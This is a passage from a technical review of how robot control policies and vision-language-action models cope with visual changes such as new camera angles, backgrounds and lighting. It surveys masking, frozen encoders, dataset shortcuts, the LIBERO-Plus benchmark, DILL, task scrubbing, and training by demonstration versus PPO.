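Masks also can't correct a change to something relevant. If the character turns from teal to pink, or the camera moves, a mask can at best pass on the altered pixels. The Masker has to work on images unlike those it was trained on, and it would probably have trouble with decoys that look exactly like the agent, though Grooten and colleagues did not test this.

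Other systems use a separate segmentation model to outline the objects in an image, then erase or paint over whatever seems irrelevant. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, note that the robot needs this extra model whenever it runs, and that the policy never learns which changes should affect its actions. Somebody must also decide which objects matter, and keeping only the arm, the target object and its container would remove an obstacle the arm has to avoid.

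Object-based inputs go further by replacing the picture with the objects' outlines or positions. Atari experiments by Blüml and colleagues suggest that such inputs can help a policy that fails to recognise an object, but not one that relies on the wrong feature.

### Frozen pretrained encoders

An alternative to masking pixels is to use an encoder pretrained on a large collection of general images and freeze its weights while the policy learns. The pretraining images include many backgrounds and kinds of lighting, and training the policy in a single scene can't narrow what the frozen encoder responds to. However, a general image encoder represents the whole picture, including the background, and it can't learn to leave the background out while its weights are frozen.

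Control experiments give some support to both arguments. PIE-G, which did well in the tests by Lyu and colleagues, takes its encoder from a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. But in the latent-vector measurements by Zelezetsky and colleagues, the pretrained DINOv2 was less robust to strong video backgrounds than an encoder trained on the task.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, although for another purpose. They used vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained models that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. A simulated robot had to place a cube on the left or the right, as instructed. In training, the background was always brown for left instructions and white for right instructions. At test time, they swapped the backgrounds.

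One of the models, SmolVLA, normally keeps its pretrained vision and language networks frozen and trains a separate part that produces the actions. It followed the background in every test episode when that part started from random weights, but never when it started from weights pretrained on other robot data. The frozen networks were the same in both cases, so freezing them did not prevent the shortcut. The version that ignored the background still placed the cube correctly only 5% of the time.

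Unfreezing the networks has risks too. Gerigk and colleagues cite studies in which retraining a whole vision-language model damaged what it had already learned. They also cite a study in which freezing the model reduced task performance without helping it understand reworded instructions.

### Supervised predictors judged as policies

Most vision-language-action models learn from demonstrations. For each recorded moment, the network receives the image and the instruction, and the loss measures how far its output is from the demonstrated action. This is ERM with the action as the label. The data and targets are fixed before training, and there is no critic.

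These models therefore lack several features that distinguish reinforcement learning from image classification, but they still act many times in a row. If moving targets and self-collected data were the main reasons policies fail under visual shifts, models trained on demonstrations should mostly avoid the problem. If they fail in the same way, ordinary supervised training on biased data is enough to cause it.

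Large robot policies also benefit from scale. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of robot data, contains more than a million episodes, and the underlying networks were also pretrained on web images. As with CLIP, that pretraining may already have covered some of the supposedly new appearances.

### How robot datasets tie the task to the scene

Large robot policies still learn shortcuts. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, asked three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently tried to pick up a coke can instead. The spoon and coke tasks come from different parts of the collection, so the policies appear to have chosen the task associated with the scene in training.

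Xing and colleagues traced this to how researchers assemble such collections. They examined 27 sub-datasets from different sources, and each covered few scenes, camera positions and tasks. By their measure, even DROID, a dataset built for variety, was several orders of magnitude less visually diverse than common image datasets. The sub-datasets also barely overlapped, so the scene reveals which one an episode came from and narrows down the task.

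They express this with the mutual information between the task-relevant factors $u$, such as the instruction, and the irrelevant factors $v$, such as the viewpoint. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no values of either, the normalised mutual information is

$$\bar I(u, v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies, in bits, of $u$ and $v$ within each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, $C$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, $C$ is 8 and $\bar I$ falls to one third. But the viewpoint still reveals the sub-dataset with certainty and rules out half of the tasks. More variety within each sub-dataset makes the shortcut less useful without removing it.

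Overlap between sub-datasets can remove it, and Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on $\bar I$ that falls to zero when the two cover exactly the same values. However, the sub-datasets must also contain those values in similar proportions. Suppose both contain tasks A and B and viewpoints A and B, but the first uses each A 95% of the time and the second uses each B 95% of the time. The overlap is complete, yet task and viewpoint match in 90.5% of the pooled episodes, and $\bar I$ is about 0.55.

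To test the main idea, they used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In training, one set of object positions always came with one range of camera angles, and a second set with another range. They swapped the pairings at test time. When the training data had little variety, all three policies failed completely. More varied camera angles within each set, or a smaller difference between the sets, reduced the policies' reliance on the shortcut and eventually allowed some success.

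Variety helped only if it did not create new correlations between tasks and irrelevant features such as viewpoint. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success on swapped task-viewpoint pairs fell to zero.

On a real arm, a pretrained model called π0 was fine-tuned on two objects, each filmed from its own camera position. When the positions were swapped, the model succeeded 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both positions raised success to 75% and removed the shortcut, although the original objects still appeared from only one position each. Generating artificial views of the original scenes from the other position instead raised success to 55%. The third object probably helped because it made camera position useless for choosing among all the tasks, much as wider exploration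 did for the coloured crosses.

Too many artificial images can also do harm. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, generated new backgrounds and lighting for robot videos and found that some mixtures of real and artificial data made training less stable. They choose the mixture before training by measuring how consistent the image features are, so they don't need test scores. This method improved success in new conditions by more than 54% on real-robot tasks such as folding clothes.

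### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the losses by type of change, with a benchmark of 10,030 variations on LIBERO tasks. Four of the seven types are visual: camera position, lighting, background textures and image noise. The other three are changes to the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction and the layout of the objects. The table gives success rates in per cent.

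| Model | Unchanged tasks | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | All seven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 55.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 53.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 61.6 |
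| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 55.2 | 88.4 | 91.6 | 73.5 | 68.4 |

New backgrounds barely affected the better models, unlike the PPO agents trained on a black background. Camera changes were a much greater problem, though some were large, with positions up to 75 degrees from the original.

A camera on the robot's wrist explains part of the pattern. The benchmark moves only the external camera, so the wrist view still shows the object from the usual angle. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate after a camera change was 46 points higher with the wrist camera than without it. The wrist camera made no difference to the background scores, so resistance to new backgrounds must come from something else, perhaps the variety of images in pretraining.

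The models could score highly without understanding the task. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and models often still went for the original object. In LIBERO training, the scene alone often reveals what to do, so a model can ignore the instruction and still succeed.

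Fei and colleagues then trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied conditions. The resulting model succeeded 92.8% of the time after camera changes and 79.5% overall, compared with 55.6% and 67.9% for a version trained on all the standard LIBERO tasks. They made the new training data with the same tools as the test, so the gain shows the value of preparing for known changes. When the robot started in a new pose, the model still succeeded only 30.3% of the time.

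Newer models do better without such preparation. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall for a model trained on the official LIBERO demonstrations, compared with 85.7% for π0.5, the successor to π0. The model reached 94.1% with new backgrounds, but according to the paper, the method does not resolve changes of viewpoint.

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared a new type of policy with baselines on 1,506 of the tasks. The results after camera changes depended on the underlying pretrained model. With one model, the new policy solved 71 tasks that its baseline failed and failed 9 that the baseline solved. With the other, the figures were 31 and 28.

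### Predicting a future without the background

Varied data do not always suffice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, therefore also change what the policy learns to predict. Their method, DILL, works as follows:

1. Alter recorded robot clips by changing the viewpoint, background, camera settings or image quality.
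2. Train a task encoder to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same clip. Train a domain encoder to give similar vectors to different clips altered in the same way. A further loss keeps the two kinds of vector from carrying the same information.
3. Train the policy to predict the task vector of the next few frames from the current image and instruction. A second vector summarises the present, and another loss discourages it from containing what the domain encoder captures.
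4. Compute the action from both vectors. The two encoders are not needed once training ends.

Predicting future images directly would reward the network for encoding the background, which is the same objection that led to CRESP. The task vector should leave out most of the background.

A LIBERO test swapped viewpoints in a similar way to Xing and colleagues' test. The basic model never completed the instructed task and followed the viewpoint in 73% of episodes. DILL completed the task in 58% of episodes and followed the viewpoint in 5%. A version that predicted ordinary future features, with the domain information left in, never completed the task.

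DILL averaged 69.1% on the four types of visual change in LIBERO-Plus, 11.4 points above the strongest baseline, OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera. Kim and colleagues compared only models that use a single outside camera, so this figure can't be compared with *ΔWAM*'s 87.8%.

| Model | Unchanged tasks | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Visual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 57.7 |
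| Basic model with DILL's altered clips | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 38.2 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

DILL's lead over OpenVLA-OFT comes from the camera tests. Without them, OpenVLA-OFT would average 73.4% and DILL 69.4%. DILL had also seen altered viewpoints during pretraining, though none of the LIBERO-Plus images. Comparing DILL with the basic model is more informative, because the two had the same altered clips and succeeded almost equally often on unchanged tasks. The 31-point difference between them must come from how DILL uses the clips.

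On a real robot, DILL raised success from 64% to 82% under changes it had not been prepared for, such as cast shadows and moving backgrounds. Kim and colleagues warn that removing too much domain information can reduce performance when a background feature matters to the task. The lower score on unchanged tasks is weak evidence of such a loss, since the basic model scored about the same.

### Making the instruction easier to use than the scene

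Whether a policy takes a shortcut depends on the model as well as the dataset. Gerigk and colleagues trained several models on the same two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. SmolVLA never switched to the task that the viewpoint had been paired with in training, while the larger π0 did in 99% of episodes. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language model with one that scores higher on general tests made shortcuts more common.

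Experiments that blocked parts of the network's attention showed that image information pulls the action towards the shortcut in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction corrects this in later layers, but in models prone to shortcuts the correction is weak or absent.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, uses the same gradient reversal as DARL, but its classifier is trained to identify the task, not the background, from the visual features, while the whole model still learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions. After training, a new classifier can still identify the task from the features, so they still contain that information. But the features keep shifting during training, which makes the instruction a more stable cue to the task.

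| Model | Success with swapped viewpoints | Episodes following the viewpoint | Success with the training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% to 73% | 0% to 0% | 62% to 74% |
| π0 | 0% to 48% | 99% to 0% | 70% to 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% to 28% | 100% to 28% | 66% to 45% |

Each cell gives the result without scrubbing, then with it. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, but the policy from the third still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time.

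Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength for each model partly by that model's success on swapped pairs, which is a form of test-domain validation. They reused the LIBERO settings on a real robot, where the colour of a cup and a towel in the background both indicated the task. Success with swapped cues rose from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 100% for a variant with an older vision-language model. Each condition had one training run.

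Task scrubbing makes information about the task harder to use from the visual features, and it works because the instruction supplies that information instead. An agent in a platform game has no such instruction. The experiments also covered only two tasks at a time, and with many tasks in one scene the classifier might interfere with features the robot needs.

### The same model trained by demonstration or by reward

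If demonstrations produce shortcuts, training the same model by reward might avoid them. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* They fine-tuned OpenVLA to put objects on a plate in simulation. One version learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner. The other trained briefly on 140 demonstrations and then with PPO, with rewards for holding the right object and for placing it. Both versions trained with the same 16 objects and 16 table appearances.

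The visual tests either used new tables or blended a changing texture into the objects and arm, or into the whole image. The tests in the last two rows are not visual. Success rates are averages over three runs.

| Test | Demonstrations | PPO | Relative fall, demonstrations | Relative fall, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| New table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
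| Weak texture on objects and arm | 71.9% | 83.3% | 7.9% | 11.2% |
| Strong texture on objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 28.7% | 32.8% |
| Weak texture on whole image | 70.8% | 85.4% | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| Strong texture on whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 35.3% | 28.9% |
| New starting pose of the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% | 56.6% | 15.0% |
| Object moves during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% | 63.4% | 20.6% |

The policy trained with PPO succeeded more often than the one trained on demonstrations, both in every test and under training conditions. The visual changes reduced both success rates by about the same proportion, on average 17.8% for demonstrations and 18.4% for PPO. Training with PPO made a large difference only when the robot or the object was in an unexpected position.

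Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method adds visual robustness beyond the variety of tables in training. Their results with more demonstrations support this. With the same 16 training tables, success on new objects and tables stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations, although they tried up to 64,000. They did not test the idea directly by varying the number of tables.

Training data may also explain PPO's advantage when objects or the robot moved. The motion planner's demonstrations followed similar paths and probably never showed a recovery from a failed grasp, while the PPO agent made mistakes and learned from them. The study varied the training method and the data together, so training a supervised model on the PPO agent's episodes would help to separate their effects. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes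 the result as a trade-off: PPO generalises better to new objects and positions but needs far more resources to train.

The LIBERO-Plus scores support the same conclusion, although less directly. RIPT-VLA, which uses reinforcement learning, scored within about 2.5 points of OpenVLA-OFT on each of the four types of visual change.

Rewards can do more if training also specifies which visual changes matter. Peng and colleagues add two terms to PPO. For each image $o$ they create a version $o^{\text{same}}$, with a different background and no distracting objects, and a version $o^{\text{diff}}$, in which the target object has moved. The total loss is

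$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o^{\text{same}})\big) - \beta \min\!\Big(c,\; D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o^{\text{diff}})\big)\Big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the terms, and $c$ limits the last one. The first added term makes the policy act alike when only the background and distractors differ. On its own, a policy that ignored the image would satisfy it perfectly. The second added term prevents this by rewarding a different response when the object moves, though it doesn't specify the right response, which still has to come from the task reward.

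This raised average success over plain PPO by 16.6 points for π0.5 and 9.1 for OpenVLA across tests with new distractors, textures, object positions, viewpoints and lighting. Success improved under new lighting even though Peng and colleagues had not varied lighting in the paired images. Their method also trains the network on extra views of every scene, so part of the improvement may come from these rather than from the two terms.
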